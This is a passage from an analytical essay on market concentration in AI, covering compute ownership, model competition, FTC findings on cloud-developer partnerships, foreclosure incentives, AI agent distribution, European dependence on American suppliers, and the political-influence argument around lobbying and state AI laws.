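Cloud spending is an imperfect measure of who controls compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI). Businesses also rent cloud services for storage, databases and ordinary software, and a company that keeps its chips for its own use may not appear in the figures. Epoch AI therefore counted the chips themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch converts different makes of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors by their rated speed, which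 only roughly reflects their performance in practice, and its data miss some owners.

Chip ownership, with 71% held by five companies, may not be more concentrated than the cloud market, where three companies hold 63%. Five equal owners with a combined 71% would contribute 1,008 points to the index, well below the three cloud companies' score. Epoch's combined figure doesn't show how unequal the five companies' shares are, so the index for ownership could be a good deal higher. The figure does show that the largest owners added chips faster than everyone else over those two years.

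In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute serves users other than the leading AI developers, though this may change. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's is probably growing even faster, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If that continues, the use of compute could become more concentrated even while its ownership does not.

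Electricity, the remaining part of compute, has no concentration index. The obstacle is connecting to the grid, and a typical new American power plant waits about five years to do so. Akimitsu finds that this delay increasingly determines who can build data centres, more than any firm's market share does.

### Four ways to count models

How concentrated model development looks depends on what one counts. The lowest figure, the index of about 490, comes from counting the 164 frontier models released in 2025 in Akimitsu's sample from Epoch's database. About twenty equally productive developers would give the same score. This is good evidence that many organisations can build a capable model, but poor evidence about market power, because a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT.

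Measuring usage corrects for that. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the model of their choice, had 19% of activity, and every other provider had less than 16%. The resulting concentration index of 1,149 is equivalent to that of a market with about nine equal firms. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, and the data leave out use of the ChatGPT app and of assistants bundled with office software. The index therefore probably understates concentration in the wider market, and Akimitsu labels it a proxy.

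Revenue would show where customers' money goes, and it would probably favour the developers of closed models, because they often charge more for the same amount of text and other companies can run a downloaded open-weight model without paying its developer. But the leading companies' revenues are hard to compare because they count partners' sales differently. Anthropic counts all of a partner's sales of products based on its models as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

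Ranking companies by the compute they own puts Oracle among the five leaders because of its data centres, but doesn't count rented chips towards the developers that use them. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of the compute that five frontier developers use for research, training and running their models.

The best measure of concentration depends on the suspected harm. Model releases show whether newcomers can enter. Usage and revenue are better guides to whether a developer could raise its prices and keep its customers. Ownership of compute matters most for foreclosure, where a supplier shuts out rivals that depend on it.

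Akimitsu also calculates an index by country, and this one is high. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 as American and Chinese developers came to account for almost all frontier models. The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released up to July, so a single model could move it by about 300 points. Data for 2025, the last complete year, are more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, and these shares alone contribute about 4,040 points to the index. That is far above the 2023 level, so the rise is real even if its size is uncertain. OpenRouter data show a similar concentration, with about 66% of activity going to Chinese open-weight models and 33% to American developers.

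The country index is not evidence of corporate concentration, because Chinese developers compete with one another as well as with American ones. Their growth is one reason the index by company is so low.

### The case that models are competitive

The White House sees little need for antitrust enforcement in AI markets. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of its National Economic Council, told an antitrust event in Washington that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". He pointed to "at least five frontier AI labs" whose models overtake one another on some test every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

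The number of labs is weaker evidence of competition than it sounds. The government's guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000, and unequal shares would push it higher, so a market needs at least six firms to fall below the threshold. Baasch's remark about overtaking is the better argument. If the best model in March is second-best by May, its developer has little time to exploit customers, however few rivals it has.

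Open-weight models add competition because any company with suitable hardware can offer them. They used to lag far behind closed models. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. By that December, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, had matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about seven months earlier.

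The delay is now shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index of capabilities, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A report by Mozilla, which advocates open-source software, also put the gap at four months for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October.

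Kimi K3.1 Pro is also cheap. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that at the model's launch in October, Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi. Matching list prices are what one would expect in a competitive market, though they can't show that one company forced the other to lower its price.

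Open-weight models trail the best closed models by three or four months, which limits what closed developers can charge for most work. A firm that uses AI to summarise contracts can save money by switching to an open-weight model. Customers who need the very best model, such as security teams racing attackers, benefit less, and the relevant market for them may be only a few companies. The competitive benefit also depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights, and Moonshot or Amazon could stop.

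### The critics' reply

Critics of the large companies answer that customers can have many models to choose from and still depend on the same few suppliers. Marciniak (2026) writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of the effects on human rights in Europe, that several models may run on one company's cloud, use one supplier's chips or reach the public through one platform. Marciniak describes a cycle in which access to compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next round of data centres. Open weights don't break this cycle by themselves, because even if Kimi's weights are free to download, somebody has to own or rent the processors that run them. Ergo comes from Amazon, the largest cloud company.

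Marciniak's article is a narrative review that collects examples of how dependence can arise but doesn't measure how often it does. The figures support its argument for chips, because no one can train a frontier model without products from a handful of manufacturers. They support it less well for cloud computing, where a developer turned away by Amazon can try Microsoft, Google, Oracle or one of the newer providers, which gives it some bargaining power. Marciniak's best answer is that a customer that has built its data, security and staff skills around one provider can't easily leave. The HHI doesn't account for these switching costs. It also measures one layer at a time, so it doesn't reflect that Google sells cloud services, designs chips and develops models, or that cloud companies have invested in the AI developers they supply.

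The premise is therefore strongest for lithography, packaging, accelerators and memory, where the dominant companies are ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and three memory makers. Most of the movement's campaigns have been against Google, Amazon and Facebook. The strongest case for calling those companies and Microsoft a bottleneck is their ownership of compute. The five largest owners' share of compute was growing, though the available scores for cloud services do not reach the level of high concentration. Akimitsu gives no index for training data, which the critique usually names alongside chips and models. The premise is weakest for models, which no company controls, judging by release and usage figures. Comparable revenue figures are the evidence most likely to change that assessment.

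## How firms control AI through cloud, investment and distribution

The strongest economic argument from the groups these foundations fund is that a company can control a market even with many rivals, if those rivals depend on it. A start-up selling an AI writing assistant might compete with Google while renting Google's processors and reaching customers through Google's phones. With fifty such start-ups, the market for writing assistants could have a very low concentration index, but Google would still have a lot of influence over which of them survived.

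### Size, integration and foreclosure

This kind of control depends on a company's position. Even an enormous company lacks it if its suppliers and customers can all go elsewhere. Google, for example, is vertically integrated from chips to customers, because it also puts its Gemini models in Android phones and the Chrome browser. FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya described the big technology companies in these terms at a 2023 event held by the Open Markets Institute and AI Now, according to AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain*. A gatekeeper is a company that other businesses have to go through to reach their customers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act also uses the word for a legal status that brings special duties.

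Neither position is illegal or necessarily harmful. Integration often cuts costs, because engineers can design a chip and a model to suit each other, and a company that supplies itself doesn't pay another firm's profit margin. The antitrust concern is foreclosure, meaning that the company might shut out rivals by refusing to deal with them, charging them more or giving them worse service.

Foreclosure costs the company money, because the rivals are also its customers. Suppose an AI developer earns $10 a month from each user of a rival's coding tool that runs on its model, and $30 from each user of its own tool. It slows the rival's access, and 100 users leave the rival's tool. If 40 of them switch to the developer's tool, it gains $1,200 a month and loses $1,000. If only 30 switch, it gains $900 and is worse off. A foreclosure argument therefore has to show both that a company could harm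 its rivals and that it would profit from doing so.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) contains the most detailed evidence on how cloud companies and AI developers deal with each other. In January 2024 the commission sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without a law enforcement purpose. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, their practical effects and any internal analysis of competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024. Staff published their findings in January 2025 but concealed many names and details to protect trade secrets, so a finding often applies to "at least one" unidentified partnership.

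Press reports and company statements had already revealed the main sums:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

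Amazon gives Anthropic cash for a stake in the company, and Anthropic pays some of the cash back for computing, which FTC staff call circular spending. The stake costs Amazon less than it appears to. For example, if Anthropic spent $4 billion on computing that cost Amazon $2.5 billion to provide, Amazon would have given up $2.5 billion for a $4 billion stake. One cloud company noted internally that it was taking little risk because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

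At least one of the companies had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and the cloud contract separately. But the internal documents suggest that several of them saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Such deals made up much of the industry's funding. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), the second chapter of AI Now Institute's report "Artificial Power", reports that big technology companies provided two-thirds of all investment in generative AI start-ups in 2023.

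A spending commitment on its own gives the investor limited control. Anthropic reportedly had five years to spend its first $4 billion with Amazon, and a minimum purchase does not stop a customer from buying more elsewhere. Anthropic took investment and computing from both Amazon and Google, which compete for cloud customers. It still depends on both suppliers, but either one would risk losing business to the other by treating Anthropic badly.

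### Exclusive and preferred access

Exclusivity is more restrictive. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. In at least one of the three partnerships, the developer effectively had to offer new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it sold them directly, and it couldn't keep substantially better models for its own service.

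Investors also had some influence over management, though the extent varied. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person served on both companies' boards for more than three years. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

Technology can tie a developer to a cloud company even after a contract ends. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds. The software for Amazon's chips doesn't work with Nvidia chips, so a developer that leaves may have to rewrite part of its code. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

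These deals could also hurt developers outside them. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power but couldn't sign long contracts. This could be a sign of foreclosure, but an ordinary shortage would have the same effect, because a supplier with too few chips will tend to favour large, reliable customers. FTC staff said only that an investor might consider limiting other developers' access, and didn't know whether the shortage had eased.

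By early 2025 Microsoft was no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, although the AI Now Institute argues that it had kept the more valuable rights. Microsoft still received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, had access to its intellectual property and was the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model. OpenAI also had leverage, because its board could invoke a clause denying Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. AI Now itself describes the two companies as mutually dependent, which is well short of Microsoft controlling OpenAI.

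### What the investors learn

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so they compete with the companies they have invested in. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the investors information that an ordinary supplier would not have. One investor saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one regarded the partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive. Knowing how much computing a leading developer will need also helps a cloud company plan its data centres and chips, and one company called this knowledge a "multi-year crystal ball".

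Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that the company could carry on without OpenAI because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". If that was true, OpenAI would have had little leverage in threatening to leave.

Information also went from investors to developers, and at least one developer sought training data from its investor's products. Developers received engineering help and discounts, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise, and gained access to business customers who already used the investor's cloud. Without this support, OpenAI and Anthropic might have grown more slowly, leaving Google with weaker competition in models. Assessing harm would require comparing the partnerships with what would have happened without them, which the FTC study was not designed to do.

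The FTC's report included no formal legal or economic analysis and reached no view on whether anyone had broken the law. Judging the effect on competition would have required evidence from companies outside the partnerships. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went a little further, saying in the agency's announcement that such deals "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of important inputs.

Two of the five commissioners objected to the staff's cautious discussion of possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the description of the deals but called the section on their implications speculation from a quick and narrow study. Ferguson said readers should skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism", but agreed that the commission should make sure large companies don't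 blunt a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority opened merger inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships and closed them. The study is very good evidence that cloud companies can influence the developers they invest in, but it contains little evidence that they have used this influence to harm competition.

### Whether cheaper models would weaken the cloud companies

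The AI Now Institute gives several reasons why DeepSeek's cheaper model didn't threaten Amazon, Microsoft and Google, although cheaper models should reduce dependence on the cloud if that dependence comes from the cost of computing. The Chinese start-up released the model, which was comparable to OpenAI's latest, in January 2025. It had apparently used a fraction of the computing power, and Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17% in a day.

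The low cost DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run. Models that reason at length before answering use a lot of computing power to answer each question, and improving on the best existing model remains expensive. AI Now expects demand to outgrow any savings, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If the cost of a query halves and people make three times as many, total spending rises by 50%. Cloud companies would collect much of that money whichever model customers chose.

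The remaining argument, about distribution, is that when good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes to companies that already have customers to sell them to. Microsoft can add AI to its office software, Google to its search engine and Meta to its advertising business. The shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell, which suggests that investors agreed. AI Now gives the example of Deloitte, a consulting firm that partners with Google Cloud and works on government contracts. AI Now reasons that Deloitte would find Google's Gemini the easiest model to include in those contracts.

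AI Now concludes that the cloud companies benefit whether computing is scarce or cheap, because scarcity makes their data centres more valuable and cheap computing lowers their costs. This is plausible for the three companies as a group, and the 55% rise in cloud spending over the year to late 2026 fits the prediction about demand. But other suppliers could meet some of that demand, since a model that needs fewer chips is easier to run on a smaller provider's cloud or a customer's own machines. AI Now responds that the smaller providers are dependent too. Its example is CoreWeave, a heavily indebted newcomer that relied on Microsoft and other large companies for most of its business, but this is only one company in early 2025. The argument is also hard to test because every outcome in it favours the same companies, though falling cloud profits alongside rising AI use would count against it.

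The same chapter argues that the companies have passed some of the risk of a collapse in demand to the public. Electricity companies are building power plants and lines for data centres whose contracts run for two years on average. If the data centres close, other customers may have to pay for them. AI Now blames demand from data centres for six rate increases in Georgia that raised household bills by 37% in less than two years, although the state's customers were also paying for two new nuclear reactors. At least 32 states offer data centres tax breaks or similar subsidies. The ability to win good terms from utilities and governments is corporate power in the wider sense, and a company could have it without shutting out competitors.

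### When it pays to give a rival worse service

A developer that sells access to its model can disadvantage rivals without changing its prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) lists slower responses, more failed requests and delayed access to new features among the methods. The owner of an application built on the model may notice only that customers are leaving. The paper focuses on inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, because applications buy it continuously and can't see whose requests the provider handles first.

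*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a companion paper, works out mathematically when this would be profitable. The model has one provider that sells inference and also runs its own application, several rivals that buy the inference for their applications, and consumers. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service each application gets, including its own. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Then the firms decide how much effort to put into their applications and what to charge, and consumers choose among them.

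The provider gives its rivals worse service than its own application if

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning users. It depends on how much inference matters to an application's quality (α), the provider's profit margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when rivals stay away. It depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival enters (ρ), how strongly entry responds to quality (η) and the quality the rivals receive (q, between 0 and 1). The provider therefore has more reason to give rivals poor service when its own application is very profitable, and less when access sells for a high price or rivals can easily leave.

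Besanson applies the model to Google, setting α at 0.80, m at 0.40, p at 0.15 and both ρ and η at 0.5, with 20 rivals. The paper doesn't give market shares, but the left side is largest when Google has half the market and each rival has 2.5%:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.025) = 0.084

The right side is 0.0375 divided by q, so it is at least 0.0375. The two sides differ by the gap in quality, which can't be more than about 0.05. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27.

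On the paper's own figures, Google has no reason to degrade its rivals' access. Under the model's formula, the quality Google gives its own application never exceeds 0.08. To favour itself, Google would have to give rivals less than that, but then the right side would be above 0.46, far more than the 0.084 Google could gain. This undermines the calibration more than the mechanism, since several of the values are judgements and a much higher profit margin would reverse the result. Still, the paper's arithmetic gives little support to its ranking of Google as the company with the strongest incentive.

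Besanson acknowledges other limits. The calibration compares risks under assumed values and does not estimate what companies do. Besanson also assumes identical rivals and a single provider, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 32%, 25% and 20% of business use of model APIs in April 2026. Many businesses also use software that sends each request to whichever model suits it, which makes it easier to leave a provider that offers poor service. The economic model fits best where an application depends on the particular features of one AI model.

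Coding tools are a good place to look for this behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Code had 54% of that segment and competed with products such as Cursor that are built on Anthropic's own models. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool. Restricting who can use a model at all could matter more. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to about a dozen partners, excluding roughly 95% of its paying customers. Such restrictions give the chosen partners an advantage, but Besanson accepts that they can benefit society if wider release would be dangerous, as it might be given Mythos's cybersecurity skills.

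Even a measured difference in service could be innocent, because a provider's own application may respond faster simply by running in the same data centre as the model. Besanson and Celani propose comparing applications in the same region, at the same load and on the same type of contract, and investigating gaps of more than about 15% that last for a week without a documented reason. Regulators could run such a test without seeing the model's weights or anyone's private data, and it would produce the kind of evidence that the foreclosure argument currently lacks.

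### Default placement and AI agents

Control over distribution could matter more as people hand tasks to AI agents, programs that can book a trip or answer an email for their user. Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that a few companies could dominate these agents. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville 2026) explains the report's reasoning. Google, Microsoft and Meta already own the products that an agent needs to work with, and can offer their agents to people who weren't looking for one. An agent with access to years of someone's email and calendar is more useful from the first day than a newcomer's agent. As people use an agent, it learns more about them and becomes harder to replace.

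Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the companies' assistants, from Gmail and Maps to Word and LinkedIn. A company with a dominant agent could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers, use personal data to set individual prices or influence which news people see. Colville says these risks are smaller where users can easily switch, so the argument depends on how easy switching will be.

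There is some evidence that Google intends to use its position in this way. Suarez and Berger report in *Agentic AI* that the US Justice Department, in its search case against Google, cited internal documents that it said showed a plan to make Gemini the "primary agent" in Chrome and favour it over rivals.

Microsoft's experience suggests that good placement may not be enough to win users. It had 450 million paid seats for its Microsoft 365 office software but only 15 million, or about 3%, for the accompanying Copilot assistant, according to figures collected by Besanson. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Microsoft responded by adding Anthropic's Claude to Copilot alongside OpenAI's models rather than shutting out a rival. ChatGPT, meanwhile, reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026 without a phone operating system or office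 suite of its own. Google's Gemini app did better than Copilot, growing from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025. Its placement on Android probably helped, but improvements in the model may have helped too.

Opponents of intervention see the struggle over placement as a sign that competition is working. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), criticises the Digital Markets Act for being built around the large platforms of the past, while accepting that the Act's concerns about them remain important. Another ICLE paper points to the rapid release of new models and argues that assistants may displace search engines and other established gateways. This argument fits ChatGPT's rise, but it is less reassuring about agents, which need access to phone functions that chatbots do not.

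In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that Google's own services can use. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, notes that this can improve privacy by letting people choose a more careful provider, but also lets another company read their messages and act for them. Google's integration of its own AI services with Android may therefore improve security as well as benefit Google commercially, and regulators have to judge each claim on its merits.

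The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, argues that agents should either serve their users or make clear when they are serving a company. Competition between agents wouldn't solve every problem the institute has raised, because a small start-up can take hidden commissions just as a monopolist can.

### Dependence in Europe

European companies and governments buy much of their computing from American suppliers. Fellows funded by the European AI & Society Fund concluded that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud, dominate the distribution of models and shape the start-up economy through their investments. They found that the three companies were also expanding into energy, biology and defence. They warned that each new investment, offer of free cloud credits or bundle of models and computing makes the three companies harder to leave.

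The fellows' work gives more detail than market shares do about how companies become dependent. But "control" is a strong word for a cloud market in which three competing companies together have somewhat over 60% of sales. Free credits are valuable to a start-up, and they become a competition problem only if leaving later is so costly that the cloud company can exploit the start-up. The Fund's summary of the findings asserts that this lock-in is growing but gives no measure of it, such as how many firms tried to switch or what it cost them.

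One of the fellows' warnings is that governments paying for "sovereign" AI, meant to reduce reliance on foreign companies, may end up spending much of the money with those same companies. The Dutch research group SOMO had made a similar point in July 2025 and called for investigations of cloud contracts and for easier switching between providers (Euronews, 2025). The risk is real if a European developer rents American computing to train its models. It is smaller if the money pays for European-owned data centres, though these would still need Nvidia's chips.

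AI Now reached a similar view in a series on Europe's AI market. The concluding article, *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026), argues that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value goes to American AI developers and then to the cloud companies behind them. It cites the German translation company DeepL's partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. It also argues that subsidies and lighter regulation do not change these incentives.

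Kaltheuner and Saari are less certain about the future than AI Now was in 2025. They say the market is both concentrated and in flux, and consider what would happen if models became interchangeable. In one scenario, profits move to chipmakers and to the cloud companies that can run models most cheaply, as "Artificial Power" predicted. In the other, AI developers escape price competition by selling agents and business software that customers find hard to remove. Europe would remain dependent in both scenarios.

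The article is less consistent about the present. It says that European consumers, businesses and public bodies can't make meaningful choices at any layer of the industry, but it also describes a meaningful choice when it says that customers are turning to open-weight models because they are cheaper and often good enough. Cheap models may also help European firms that use AI without developing it. The OECD finds that AI can lower smaller companies' costs and let them do work that once required a larger staff, so a country could pay American suppliers a lot and still benefit overall. How long that would last depends partly on the buyers. Kaltheuner and Saari point out that large customers can insist on being able to move their work to another provider, and a government has the most power to do so before it signs the contract.

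## The argument that corporate concentration is the central AI problem

The groups these foundations fund think dependence on a few suppliers matters to everyone, not just to the businesses that may pay more for computing. They connect the companies' power with low pay, surveillance, pollution and unsafe products, and some of their arguments for that connection are much easier to defend than others.

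### Three claims about concentration

The literature often conflates three claims about concentration: that it is one harm among many, that it makes other harms worse, and that it is their root cause. Each implies a different policy. If it is one harm among many, a government can use antitrust law against it and other laws against pollution or surveillance. If it makes other harms worse, weakening the largest companies should reduce those harms without ending them. If it is the root cause, laws against particular harms will keep failing until someone breaks the companies' control.

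More than 90 public interest organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025, a day before the White House published its own AI plan. According to Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*, its priorities are open and competitive AI systems, transparency and oversight, and protection for workers, consumers and communities. The plan relies on only the mildest form of the argument about concentration, since a group can support all of these priorities without believing that monopoly causes the other problems. That probably helped so many to sign.

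Marciniak argues that concentration makes other harms worse but does not in itself violate anyone's rights. On this account, the danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and can't get those decisions reviewed. Only the difficulty of replacing the provider depends directly on market structure, so Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient.

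### From "Unchecked Power" to "Artificial Power"

Omidyar Network's *Unchecked Power* (February 2020), subtitled "The root of big tech issues", lists disinformation, surveillance, addiction, the decline of journalism and other harms, and holds that they are "rooted in the leading technology platforms' unchecked exercise of power". Omidyar Network's targets at the time were search engines, social networks and online shops.

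The paper then qualifies this by also blaming business models, lax regulation and outdated rules on privacy and online content. It gives four reasons why the companies became so powerful: a belief that regulation stifles innovation, lawmakers' poor grasp of technology, the companies' spending on lobbying, publicity and acquisitions, and the weakness of public interest groups, some of which took the companies' money. On this account, weak regulation lets companies grow, and their size helps them keep regulation weak. This cycle has no single root cause, so a government could try to break it by passing a privacy law or by splitting up Facebook.

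AI Now applied a harsher version of the argument to AI in June 2025. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". They want people to focus less on whether ChatGPT is useful and more on whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. For contributions and feedback they thank, among others, Barry Lynn of Open Markets and staff of the American Economic Liberties Project, the Economic Security Project and the Athena Coalition, all part of the network that the Anti-Monopoly Fund had supported or housed.

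Omidyar Network had granted that the platforms gave their users "widespread conveniences and value", and wanted them better governed. Brennan and colleagues say that AI consistently fails the average member of the public and that the pursuit of ever larger models was a mistake. They date that pursuit to about 2012, when researchers found that existing methods improved greatly with more data and computing power, which suited the companies that already had the most of both. They are also less interested in market power itself, and write of a "tech oligarchy" that uses AI as an excuse to rewrite social and economic rules.

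Their evidence includes the economics of cloud computing and more than a decade of cases in which employers and public agencies used automated systems on people who had no say. Some nursing platforms make nurses bid against one another for shifts, which pushes wages down. The payments company Klarna boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 people, and had cut its headcount by 38% by 2025.

The bad cases are real, but a collection of them can't show what AI does on balance. Marciniak cites experiments in which generative AI improved workers' performance, and points out that who benefits depends on wages, prices, taxes and bargaining. *Artificial Power*'s account of the technology is also dated. It describes AI as prone to fail at basic tasks and without any profitable use in sight, but models have become far more capable since. *Artificial Power* says its argument about power holds whether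 or not AI works, and if anything the argument matters more when AI works well.

Brennan and colleagues propose a strategy in five parts:

- **Everyday interests.** Campaign on matters that affect people's living standards, such as data centres, cuts to public services, and prices or wages set by algorithm.
- **Workers.** Organise them to bargain over AI, which the authors call the clearest path to protecting the public.
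- **"Zero trust" rules.** Ban the most harmful uses outright, regulate AI from data collection to final use, and stop companies from assessing their own models.
- **Alliances.** Connect specialists in areas such as privacy, national security and competition, who tend to work on one issue at a time.
- **Alternatives.** Promote innovation that doesn't have AI at its centre.

Antitrust is a smaller part of this list than the thesis would suggest. The paper supports breaking up big companies and praises the government's cases against Google and Meta, but it relies mostly on unions, local campaigns and direct prohibitions. Those tools are sensible if concentration makes other harms worse, but someone who thought concentration was the root cause of those harms would probably start by reducing the companies' control.

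### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the root claim runs:

1. A few companies control what AI needs.
2. Their control gives them political influence.
3. They use the influence to block rules and to steer how AI is used.
4. Harms to workers, privacy, the environment and safety will therefore persist until somebody breaks the control.

Market-share data support the argument's opening premise far better for chips than for models. The rest of the argument is about politics, and these data can't show whether it is correct.

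### From market control to political influence

Concentration makes lobbying easier. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $100 million a year. If the industry has five equal companies, each would lose $20 million a year, so any one of them would gain by paying for a $5 million campaign that stopped the rule. If it has a thousand, each would lose $100,000 and would rather let the others pay. Small companies can pool their money through a trade association, but somebody has to persuade them to join and contribute.

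The AI industry spends heavily on lobbying. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is nearly as much as the $6.4 million in documented grants since 2023 to AI Now, the fellows studying AI and market power, and the main anti-monopoly groups.

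Lobbying spending doesn't closely follow control of AI's inputs. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI accelerators, yet it spent $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026 while Anthropic spent $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year. Meta's was almost flat, and had already reached $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Much of the growth therefore came from a challenger, which suggests that having more strong AI companies could increase total lobbying.

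The totals also combine spending for different purposes, so they don't show how much of the money opposed regulation. Meta and Google lobby on tax, copyright and online safety as well as AI. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects, in the second quarter, according to Axios's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Brennan and colleagues argue more convincingly that the government has come to depend on the companies. Seven technology firms made up more than 30% of the S&P 500's value in 2025. Presidents of both parties treated American AI as a national asset in a race with China, and several people from the industry took senior government jobs. An administration that thinks the country would be badly hurt if Nvidia failed will protect the company without much lobbying.

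Such dependence has limits. The Biden administration restricted chip exports despite objections from Nvidia and Oracle, which lost customers. The Trump administration later lifted a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* counts among the rewards for heavy spending. But it also continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta. Brennan and colleagues answer that the administration wanted to punish the companies for censorship and did not intend to weaken their hold on AI. They may be right about the motive, but Google and Meta, which have two of the country's best-funded lobbying operations, still failed to get the cases dropped.

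### The fight over state AI laws

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI is the best test of whether the companies can turn influence into policy. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions into their draft budget bill. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but the draft contained no federal rules to replace those of the states.

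The anti-monopoly movement joined a broad opposition to the proposed ban. Courtney Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, called it "a blank check for Big Tech" and a "corporate coup" in the institute's statement *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs*. The statement says the proposal's text came straight from Silicon Valley's playbook, but gives no evidence of who wrote it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

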